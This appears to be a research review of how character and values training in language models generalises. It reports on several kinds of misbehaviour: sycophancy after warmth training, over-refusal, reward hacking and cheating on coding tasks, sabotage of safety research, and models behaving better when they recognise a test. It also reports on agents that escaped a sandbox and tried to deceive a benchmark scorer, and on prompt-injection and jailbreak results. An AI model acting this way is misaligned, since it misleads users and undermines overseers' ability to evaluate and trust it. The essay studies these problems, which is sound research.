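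On five standard benchmarks, Maiya and colleagues report notable losses only for the misaligned persona. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, also fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing constitution and to 47.4% with the loving one, with standard errors of only about 1.2 points. This drop is odd for a persona that is supposed to tell hard truths. However, Gemma's score rose slightly with both constitutions, and Qwen gained more than ten points on a common-sense test, so some of these changes may come from how the models handle the test format.

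### Manner and content

Maiya and colleagues say that character training changes how a model responds more than what it says. For instance, when a user asks where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and poetic versions of the model all decline to help, but in different styles.

Some other examples do show a change in content. When a user asks how to convince a doctor that an MRI scan is unnecessary, the original Llama treats this as a request to deceive the doctor and refuses. The flourishing version advises against avoiding the scan, asks why the user is hesitant and offers to discuss alternatives. This fits a statement in its constitution about interpreting requests charitably. The flourishing version's answer is more caring, but it wrongly lists radiation exposure as a possible concern, since MRI scans use no ionising radiation.

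The misaligned persona changed the advice much more. When asked how to assert control in a relationship, the original Llama recommended clear boundaries and compromise, while the misaligned version suggested making the partner feel guilty and withholding affection.

Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. Maiya and colleagues think this may be because its constitution instructs it to give misleading information. If so, a disposition it learned in conversation also affected its answers to multiple-choice questions. But it may instead have lost some knowledge, and the misaligned Qwen's score barely changed.

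### Self-reports and behaviour

Most of the self-written transcripts are descriptions of the model's own character, so training on them should make it better at describing its character, but its behaviour may not match the descriptions. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard personality questionnaires and then tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, a model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over when some carry penalties. In another, it answers a moral dilemma, and the researchers check whether it changes its answer when it sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

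Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction psychologists expect in people, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the largest models did better, but only Qwen3-235B, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues then told the models to be agreeable. The models' questionnaire answers strongly predicted which of them had received this instruction (regression coefficient 3.95), but how often they gave in to a user's opinion barely predicted it (0.03).

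This experiment tested prompts, which were the weakest method in the tests by Maiya and colleagues, so character training might change behaviour more. Human personality is also a demanding standard, since a model could be consistently friendly without giving in to people, and a developer might even want that. But the result is a good reason not to treat what a model says about its character as evidence of how it behaves. In the shipping experiments, models likewise kept expressing the same preferences after their behaviour had changed.

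### Side effects of training for warmth

Training that is meant to change only a model's style can also change its conduct. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote the assistant's answers in real conversations to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They then used SFT to train five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers.

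The models then made more factual mistakes. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was about 7.4 points, but it was 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

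Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the damage. The warm models' shorter answers explained only a little of it.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that this happens because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, and models learn both habits together from human text. This fits the persona account of emergent misalignment. Warm answers are evidence that the assistant is a comforting person, who may prefer to agree with someone who is upset rather than correct them.

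Standard tests mostly missed the problem. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on school mathematics and general knowledge, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on general knowledge. The benchmarks that Maiya and colleagues used would probably miss much of the problem too, since none of them involves an upset user with a mistaken belief.

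Anthropic's 2024 list of traits includes both a warm relationship with users and a commitment to telling them the truth. Combining the two might prevent the side effect, but Anthropic's account doesn't report a test of this.

### Character in choices and tool use

The tests so far say little about what a model does when a trait conflicts with another goal. Two experiments from 2026 come closer.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models to be cautious with resources such as money. The hope is that a misaligned but cautious AI would accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. Their target is a precise degree of caution, given by the utility function

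u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is the amount in dollars. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A coin flip between $100 and nothing has an expected utility of −(0.5e⁻¹ + 0.5), or about −0.684, which is also the utility of a certain $38. The model should therefore prefer a certain $40 to the coin flip, but prefer the coin flip to a certain $5.

Each model trained on open-ended situations, and its teacher was a copy of the same model with the constitution in its prompt. The training data excluded multiple-choice gambles with numerical probabilities, which is the format of the main test. The models still became more cautious on that test, especially the two Gemma models.

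The researchers then changed the format, such as by hiding the decision inside a larger piece of work or requiring a tool call. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the multiple-choice gambles. With Gemma, however, direct training worked as well or better. The Qwen figures for character training are also somewhat inflated because they come from the best of 12 constitutions.

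Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than procedures for handling risky decisions, which supports the idea of training a character instead of a rule. But as side effects, all four models became more inclined toward immediate rewards, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble near the threshold. The money was imaginary, so the experiment shows that a trait can carry over to tool calls, but not that it would persist in a real conflict with the model's task.

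*It's Just a Small Weapon* tests more broadly whether models follow a constitution. Researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three versions of a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. Afterwards, the trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, which the original model rarely did.

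The other rules had less effect. The models gamed the scoring less often on short written tasks, such as a thank-you note that earns points for words like "grateful". But on coding tasks where they had tools and could pass only by cheating, they cheated about as often as the original model. On an agentic misalignment test, two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original, and the third about as often. The models lied less often after training on documents and example answers, but their rate of lying returned almost to its original level after RL that rewarded following the constitution.

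So the models learned to express preferences very well without becoming safer agents. The original model already partly followed the rules on harm, honesty and gaming, which left less room for improvement than with cheese. The experiment also used one fairly small model and trained it only once on each constitution, so a larger or better-designed experiment might find a bigger effect.

Even ordinary working habits can be hard to pass from one model to another. *AgentHabit* (2026) describes training Gemma 4 12B on records of Opus, a more capable model, doing everyday tasks. The similarity between their habits barely changed. It was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after SFT and 0.607 after DPO. The records showed how Opus worked but did not describe its character, so this isn't a test of character training. But it suggests that a few examples of good agents at work may not be enough to make another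 model behave like them.

### A style, a disposition or both

Minder and colleagues define a persona in a way that helps separate style from values. Someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends is still the same person, as long as their values stay the same. By this definition, if a model stays sarcastic after every instruction to stop, that is good evidence that its style is stable, but not that its values are. An honest assistant should be able to change its tone whenever a user asks and still refuse to deceive anyone.

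Character training has changed models' dispositions as well as their style. The misaligned persona gave worse advice, and the cautious models made different choices in formats they had not trained on. Warmth training made models more willing to agree with false beliefs, a disposition its designers had not deliberately put in the data.

There is much less evidence that describing a virtue to a model makes it act on that virtue when it has a reason not to. The model would have given most of the honest and harmless answers anyway, so training on them may change how it describes itself more than how it behaves under pressure.

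## How far does a trained trait carry to other traits, subjects and settings?

Good conduct learned in one subject can carry over to very different ones. In OpenAI's experiments, rewarding good answers about health made a model less likely to cheat on coding tasks. Effects on other traits are harder to predict, because strengthening one value often weakens another. Models that behave well in conversation also sometimes misbehave when they use tools as agents.

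### Rewarding good conduct across subjects

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's experiments with 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and 12 subjects, from medicine to games. A model wrote each training conversation from a description of one trait and one subject, and each conversation came with criteria for scoring the reply.

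In one example, a warehouse director wants the status lights on the warehouse's 620 robots to look brighter for a VIP visit in 50 minutes. This requires new firmware, and most of the robots are in the middle of a job. The criteria reward the least risky plan that works, such as updating only a few robots that are charging, with a way to undo the change.

These conversations made up 5% of the RL data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computing power, but entirely on the standard mixture.

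On new conversations that tested seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, health advice and many other topics. Its average advantage there was 9.1 points. Dividing 9.1 by 20.1 gives a transfer ratio of about 0.45, while most of the ratios for skills were below 0.2. The 0.45 figure is only approximate because the evaluations use different scales.

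Of the 44 improvements, 30 were statistically significant, and scores fell significantly on three evaluations. The paper doesn't name the nine evaluations that showed no improvement, so it is hard to tell whether they have anything in common. Two of the nine used data from real ChatGPT traffic. The average gain on the 16 evaluations that used such data was only 3.6 points, so the average on the other 37 was about 11.5. The effect on everyday use is therefore probably smaller than the overall average suggests.

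The reward affected the results more than the conversations did. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. On ten representative evaluations, this model showed no significant improvement over the baseline, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. Similarly, training on the dilemmas in Anthropic's difficult-advice data had little effect until Claude rewrote the responses to fit the constitution.

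Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. Across the alignment evaluations, the refusal rate was 23.9% after trait training and 13.2% for the baseline. On a test of emotional reliance on the model, the rates were 40% and 7%. Refusals in everyday chat also rose, from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues argue that refusals don't explain the gains. When they compared only prompts that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of those evaluations test the trained traits themselves, and without them the average falls to 0.061. On the tests for scheming, deception in written reasoning and deception involving images, the advantage is about 0.01 or less, so most of the improvement there seems to involve prompts that at least one of the models refused. Refusing may be the right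 response to a request to deceive someone, but a model can learn to refuse without becoming more honest in the answers it gives.

### One subject at a time

Two further runs restricted the subjects. In the first, the 5% of special data consisted only of health conversations. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and 14 of these improvements were significant. The average improvement was 11.3 points, and the model did significantly worse on one evaluation.

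The largest effect the paper describes in detail was on coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, where the score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score for avoiding deception in written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. A rise from 0.840 to 0.877 on a general misalignment test could have been chance.

The second run used every subject except health and science. Its gains on health and mental health evaluations were similar to those of the model trained on all subjects, which had improved on nine out of ten. Overlap between training and test subjects therefore can't explain most of the transfer.

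Skills rarely spread this far between subjects, but the result fits the persona account of emergent misalignment. If the same mechanism works for good conduct, rewarding careful medical answers would strengthen a careful persona, and the model would also take more care when writing code.

The baseline was trained only on OpenAI's standard tasks, though, and RL on such tasks can teach a model to exploit flaws in scoring. Part of the difference may be that the baseline got worse during training and the trait data kept the other model from doing the same. The trait-trained model also scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software problems (30.5% against 23.4%), so the trait data seems to have changed how the model does its work as well as how it treats people.

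### Resistance to later pressure

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to push the models towards bad conduct. A prompt that asked for misleading medical guidance cut the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained model's score fell from 0.455 to about 0.336, less than half as large a drop. A prompt that asked for careful medical guidance helped both models about equally. The trait-trained model was therefore harder to steer towards harm, but not less responsive to instructions in general.

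They also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Evaluation | Comparison model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the bad behavior spread much less to other areas in the trait-trained model. The comparison model was not the baseline from the other experiments, and it had not gone through any RL, as Jagadeesh and colleagues explain in their summary for OpenAI's alignment blog. A lot of RL on ordinary tasks might make a model's character equally hard to change, so we can't attribute this resistance to the trait data. The experiment needed a third model that had gone through standard RL and was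 then trained on the same bad advice.

### From one value to another

OpenAI's model learned 15 traits together, so its results don't show how training one trait affects the others. There is some reason to expect a connection, because Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found that models that did well on one tended to do slightly better on others, with an average correlation of 0.107.

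Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied the connections between values directly by training models on one value at a time. They took 66 values from Claude's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone and considering third parties. They found enough data to train on 49 of these with DPO, using 4,000 pairs of better and worse answers per value. They also trained models with SFT on 5,000 synthetic examples per value. They used both methods on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then tested how training on each value affected all 66.

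The tests were 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Another model judged how far each response followed each value. Averaging these judgements over all the scenarios that involve a value gives a score a before training and a′ after it, both between 0 and 1. The measure of transfer is then

- (a′ − a) ÷ (1 − a) if the score rose
- (a′ − a) ÷ a if the score fell

Suppose that a model scores 0.60 on considering third parties. If training on honest feedback raises this to 0.70, the result is 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25, because training closed a quarter of the remaining gap. If it lowers the score to 0.45 instead, the result is −0.15 ÷ 0.60 = −0.25, because the model lost a quarter of what it had. (These numbers are invented.)

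Using the second formula as well as the first keeps results from falling below −1. With the first formula alone, the denominator is tiny when a value starts near 1, so even a moderate fall produces a large negative number. One result for Qwen3-8B was −6.20 for this reason.

The average effect on the trained value was between 0.26 and 0.42, depending on the model and method. Other values often changed a lot too. For Qwen3-8B trained with DPO, the average effect was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18 on each other value, ignoring direction. In the worst case, training on one value removed most of the model's adherence to another (an effect of −0.79).

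These numbers can't show whether training made a model better overall. Each scenario forces a choice between two values, so a gain for one is normally a loss for the other. A model that became more considerate and more honest by the same amount might still make the same choices. The test is better at showing which values rise and fall together.

Those patterns varied little between models trained with the same method. When Liu and colleagues compared the full tables of effects, the tables for any two models trained with DPO had a correlation of about 0.9, as did those for any two trained with SFT. The correlation between a DPO table and an SFT table was only 0.58 to 0.69, even for the same base model. So the kind of training data and method influenced the side effects more than the size or maker of the model did. The side effects of training in BabyAI, however, differed even between two sizes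 of the same model.

### Which values go together

Similar descriptions were almost useless for predicting which values would strengthen each other. Liu and colleagues compared the similarity of the values' written descriptions with the measured transfer and found a correlation of 0.05.

Comparing examples of behaviour predicted transfer much better than comparing descriptions, and comparing the models' internal activity predicted it best. For each value, the researchers had the base model write responses that supported the value and responses that opposed it, then calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two sets, called a persona vector. Similarity between these vectors had a correlation of up to 0.45 with transfer, and making the vectors required no training on the value. This measure is useful but far from reliable, since a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only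 about a fifth of the variation in the rankings.

The vectors also group values in a way that reflects their effects. Liu and colleagues applied them to 266 values from real conversations with Claude and found four groups:

- attunement, which includes supporting healthy relationships and emotional growth
- rigour, which includes careful reasoning and doing tasks well
- stewardship, which covers the welfare of society and third parties
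- integrity, which covers professional norms and intellectual honesty

Within each of these groups, the constitution's values tended to have similar effects on the rest of a model's behavior. The groups predicted this similarity better than two existing classifications based on descriptions or theories of human values.

The best-documented harm is that training for kindness can make models less honest. Warmth training, described in the previous section, made models more willing to agree with false beliefs. Liu and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Arnav Arora and others, in which training on a variety of good values made models more validating and sycophantic. A developer who wants both kindness and honesty therefore can't assume that improving one won't affect the other.

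A model may also be more likely to return to its values after violating them if those values fit together. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 random sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated one of the values into the conversation as if the model had written it, and had the user ask to hear more. Models were more likely to return to their values when the values in their set had similar persona vectors (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions had no significant effect. A developer could compare the persona vectors of the values in a draft constitution before training on it, although these sets are much simpler than a real constitution.

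### From chat to tools

Safety training on chat conversations can fail to stop a model from misbehaving in agentic tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about reward hacking, then trained it with RL on tasks where it could cheat. The model learned to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety research. Standard safety training based on human feedback then made it behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites this result to argue that current alignment methods focus too much on models without tools.

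A developer who tested only in chat could easily have concluded that the model was fixed, although it was still dangerous in the setting where it could do the most damage.

A model with no history of cheating can still behave differently when it has tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the same prompts with and without tools. Violations rose substantially when tools were available, even for prompts that the model had fully refused in text. Sometimes the model wrote a refusal and made the prohibited tool call anyway. Safety training had shaped what the model wrote, but it carried over only partly to the model's tool calls.

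Safe action may also be harder to generalise in principle. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) describes training agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that completes tasks while ignoring safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

According to the paper, this happens because what counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way. A careful agent makes a backup before deleting files and checks the recipient before sending a payment. Both precautions come from the same concern, but neither follows from the other. An agent could want to be careful and still not know what care requires, so this part of safety is more like a skill than a disposition. If the paper is right, safety training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough, however well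 the agent learns them.

Anthropic tried a much simpler remedy. Most of its older RL safety environments were chats with little or no system prompt, in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to trick the model. Kutasov and colleagues left the user's messages unchanged but added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described a situation where helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always talking to the model, so the new environments still didn't resemble settings where an agent works alone.

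Adding these environments to the training made the model improve faster on the honeypot tests. The report's introduction describes the reduction in misalignment as substantial, while its results section describes the effect as small but significant. The second description seems safer. The tools and the system prompts changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. The tool descriptions may have taught the model that its usual standards still apply when tools are present. The system prompts may instead have taught it not to accept a convenient excuse, which would also help in the blackmail test.

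Good conduct sometimes carries over to tool use without training specifically for it, as it did after the difficult-advice training. OpenAI's trait training didn't specifically reward good conduct with tools either, but it lowered the rate of misalignment on a test of deceptive tool use from 91.3% to a still high 67.8%.

### Alignment data that a program can generate or check

Most data for training conduct needs a person or a model to judge the responses. For a few kinds of conduct, a program can generate the problem or check the answer, as it can for a puzzle. These cases help separate the effect of the subject matter from that of the method.

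An early example is training against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues took existing questions with known answers and added a user's opinion, chosen regardless of the correct answer. Agreeing with the user was often wrong, so training favored ignoring the opinion.

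Consistency training doesn't need the right answers, because it uses the model's own responses as targets. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's response to a plain question. They then added a remark such as "I like answer A" to the question and used SFT to make the model give its original response. In a second version, they trained the model's internal activity to stay close to what it had been for the plain question.

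The training questions came from three collections, and the test used a fourth, MMLU. Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally well. With the second version, the small model Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 64% of the time, up from 49%. The first version did not reduce accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions, and it slightly improved accuracy for two larger models. The reduction in sycophancy clearly transferred to new questions, but the test used the same format as the training, multiple choice with a suggested answer.

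The same method worked against jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to disguised requests as it did to plain ones. On ClearHarm, a separate set of harmful requests, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The tests included some jailbreaks that were not in the training data. However, the model had partly learned to refuse anything that resembled a jailbreak, so it also became substantially less willing to answer harmless requests that looked harmful.

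Consistency training can only spread behavior the model already shows. The researchers had to discard requests that the model answered harmfully even when they weren't disguised, because training on those would have taught it to be consistently unsafe.

### Training a model to know whose instructions count

OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest that alignment data has come to a puzzle generator. It is meant to make a model follow the instruction hierarchy ("IH") even when someone is trying to trick it. This hierarchy ranks conflicting instructions by priority, with the system message first, then the developer, then the user, and finally any text that a tool returns.

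In one task, the system message bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for a definition of it. A good answer describes a tiny picture element without using the word, and a short Python program checks that the word is absent. A second model, the attacker, writes a message meant to make the trained model break the rule, tests whether it works, and revises it. The attacks therefore get harder as the trained model improves, but the rule and the checking program stay the same.

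Guo and colleagues kept the tasks simple so that a failure would show a problem with priorities rather than with ability. They also included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a question about a password that the system message says is not confidential, and counted refusals of these requests as failures.

They trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks with RL. Its average score rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on 16 tests, some similar to the training tasks and some quite different. The table shows some of the less similar tests. Its last column gives the share of the remaining gap that training closed, calculated with the formula for gains from the study of 66 values.

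| Test | Before | After | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| System message against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Malicious text in tool results (OpenAI) | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt injection (CyberSecEval 2) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

Malicious instructions in a tool's output are a serious problem for agents, and training on word games taught the model to ignore them. But the model did not improve on conflicts between the system message and the developer, even though the same hierarchy governs them. The perfect result also comes from a fixed set of attacks. People who could adapt their attacks, and were paid to break the model's rules on the training tasks, still succeeded in 11.7% of cases after training, down from 36.2% before.

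The training also made the model safer when the system message contained a safety policy. Its rate of unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, although no program could have graded those responses. But the model had probably learned to follow the policy more reliably rather than to care more about what the policy protects, so its safety would still depend on someone writing a good system message.

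The model became slightly worse in ordinary use. Its win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a measure of whether users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

This training transferred much more broadly than most puzzle training did, even though the method was similar. One likely reason is that all the tests require deciding which instruction to follow, while island puzzles and number puzzles share no such step. GPT-5-Mini also already made the right decision most of the time, so training only had to make an existing habit reliable.

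### Predictions 3, 4 and 5

The third prediction was that variety would widen transfer if it changed what the model had to do. IH-Challenge provides the best support. When Guo and colleagues left out the harmless requests that look forbidden, the model became slightly more robust but refused far too much, and its helpfulness score on safety conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Those requests mattered because refusing them was wrong. Anthropic's result fits the prediction less well, since the added tools gave the model nothing new to do. Variety of subject also seems less important for conduct than for a skill, given how widely the health-only training transferred.

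The fourth prediction, that familiar conduct would carry further than newly invented conduct, is largely untested. Honesty and caution are familiar from human writing, and training on them carried far. Consistency training works entirely by extending what a model already does. The instruction hierarchy is a developer's invention, but GPT-5-Mini already understood it well before this training, so its success doesn't count against the prediction. A proper test would compare familiar and unfamiliar conduct in one experiment. The 66 values would suit such a test because they include both honest feedback and more unusual conduct, such as questioning whether human ideas about death apply to an AI.

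The fifth prediction was that a change of interface could cancel the gains. This happened with the model that behaved well only in chat, but it doesn't always happen. Training on advice conversations improved conduct in the honeypots, and training on word games improved resistance to malicious tool results. Adding tools to the training data helped, as predicted, but only a little. The evidence doesn't yet explain why some good conduct carries over to tool use and some doesn't, so a developer has to test each case with tools before relying on it.

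## How can a general disposition be told from a practised answer to tests?

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes good conduct much harder to demonstrate than skill. A model that recognises a blackmail scenario as a test can pass just by declining, whether or not it would decline in real work, but it still has to solve a hard mathematics problem that it recognises as a test question. Training on staged scenarios may increase evaluation awareness.

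An invented study shows the problem. A developer trains a model on 10,000 conversations in which an assistant refuses to falsify records. On a staged test, the share of runs in which the model falsifies records falls from 20% to 1%. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the model never misbehaves when it recognises the test. Then

measured misconduct = (1 − a) × m

where a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, and m is its rate of misconduct in the other runs. Two very different models fit the result:

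| | Recognises the test (a) | Misconduct when it doesn't (m) | Measured misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Learned honesty | 20% | 1.25% | 1% |
| Learned to spot tests | 96% | 25% | 1% |

In real work that gives no reason to suspect a test, the honest model would falsify records in about 1% of cases and the test-spotting model in 25%.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Something like this may have happened to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two released models that Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots. Anthropic tested the finished model on 100 new honeypots very similar to those used in training. The model did nothing harmful in any of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

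Outside testers also saw more awareness of being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research counted unambiguous references to being evaluated in 58% of its runs, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Yet when AISI asked the model to sort test scenarios from real ones, it did about as well as earlier models. Training had apparently made the model more likely to consider that it was being tested, but no better at telling when it was.

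Anthropic found signs of this change inside the model by comparing it with an early snapshot from post-training. On the honeypot prompts, the feature that had grown most was one for fake or suspicious content, while the features had hardly changed on ordinary pretraining text. During training, the model had also made remarks about being tested, mostly in environments about high-stakes agentic misconduct. Anthropic expects that this awareness is related to the model's new training on behaviours like those in the tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* similarly describes a model that appeared to learn to recognise when researchers were testing it.

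Discarding the runs in which a model says it suspects a test isn't enough, because it can also suspect one without saying so. Anthropic therefore used activation steering to suppress 14 internal directions that seemed related to awareness of being tested. Ten were single features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real. The table shows how often the model misbehaved.

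| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misconduct | Highest misconduct with awareness suppressed | Sonnet 4's misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots like the training data | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

With only 100 prompts, the difference between 9% and 11% could easily be chance. So on the honeypots, awareness of being tested may account for most of the improvement since Sonnet 4, although suppressing most of the directions produced misconduct rates of only 0% to 5%. On research sabotage, most of the improvement remained. The model seems to have learned both to behave better and to spot tests, in proportions that depend on the test.

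Steering is imprecise, so the rates could be too high or too low. Suppressing ten random features caused no misconduct, so disturbing the model wasn't enough to cause it. But suppressing a direction that represents awareness might also suppress some of the model's ethics, and steering can damage its reasoning. In one honeypot, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when a model misbehaves without steering. Steering may also have left some awareness in place, in which case the true rate would be higher.

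Suppressing awareness of being tested raised misconduct much more in an earlier snapshot than in the later model, sometimes above Sonnet 4's rate. Later training had therefore improved the model's conduct in some way that didn't depend on recognising tests, which is somewhat reassuring.

In one of Anthropic's automated audits, the model managed mining equipment and learned that runoff was poisoning villages downstream. Normally it wrote that this looked like a test and refused to take part. When Anthropic suppressed the model's feature for suspicious content, it kept up production and called the harm to health a "manageable trade-off". Most such failures involved going along with harmful instructions, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to deceive its evaluators. Recognising a test may remind the model of its principles, which is more innocent than deception, but it would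 still lack that reminder in real work.

On the Alignment Forum, Pan argues that awareness of being tested seems to have made Sonnet 4.5 appear better behaved in alignment tests. The steering results support this for the honeypots, but much less clearly for the other two tests. Kutasov and colleagues later called training so close to a test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect.

### Newer models

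Evaluation awareness has persisted since Anthropic stopped using honeypot data. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more stated awareness of being tested than in earlier models, and internal activity that largely distinguishes tests from real use. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. For the more capable Mythos 5, it reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, some of it unstated. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, while its internal activity suggested that it represented those actions as wrong.

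Anthropic now measures whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its decisions. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the model's internal state treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means this state is connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The essay's main criticism is that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved without this awareness. The 43% could include many cases where the model would have done the right thing anyway. A suppression experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 would help to estimate how many.

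A model's written reasoning may become a less reliable sign of whether it is responding to a test. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about oversight or grading that lies outside a scenario's story, and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible as training continues. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn asks how far the remaining runs can be trusted when a model shows awareness of being tested in 20% of them.

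Knowing about a test can also make an agent behave worse, because an agent that cares about its score has a reason to cheat when it is being scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

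### When practice questions resemble the test

Skill benchmarks can also overstate what a model has learned, even though recognising them doesn't help the model. Developers usually divide a benchmark into questions for training and questions for testing. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared RL on the training questions with RL on the test questions, and called the difference in scores the Oracle Performance Gap.

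Training a model on the exact test questions gave it almost no advantage over the ordinary model, so the benchmark could no longer separate better methods from worse ones. The same methods did poorly when the researchers changed the kind of data, the difficulty or the facts that a question assumed.

Sonnet 4.5's 100 honeypots resemble such a test split, so its score of 0% on them is weak evidence about its conduct elsewhere.

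### Seven checks

A convincing study of conduct training needs several checks, because each excludes a different explanation for a good score.

1. Tests at several distances from the training data, including some with a new temptation and a new format. These show whether the model learned a habit tied to the training scenarios.

2. A baseline trained with the same amount of computing power on other data. Without one, the improvement might come from any further training. The models should also be equally capable, since a model that has become worse at using tools may do less harm by accident. In its midtraining study, OpenAI confirmed that its three models had similar scores on science questions and programming problems.

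3. Tests that other people wrote and kept private. These keep a developer from choosing data to suit its own test. A model may also know a published test from pretraining, which Kutasov and colleagues avoided by using models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail test.

4. Actions as well as self-reports, since models often describe their character better than they live up to it.

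5. Another round of tests after later training, especially RL on demanding tasks. Good conduct that disappears at this stage won't reach users.

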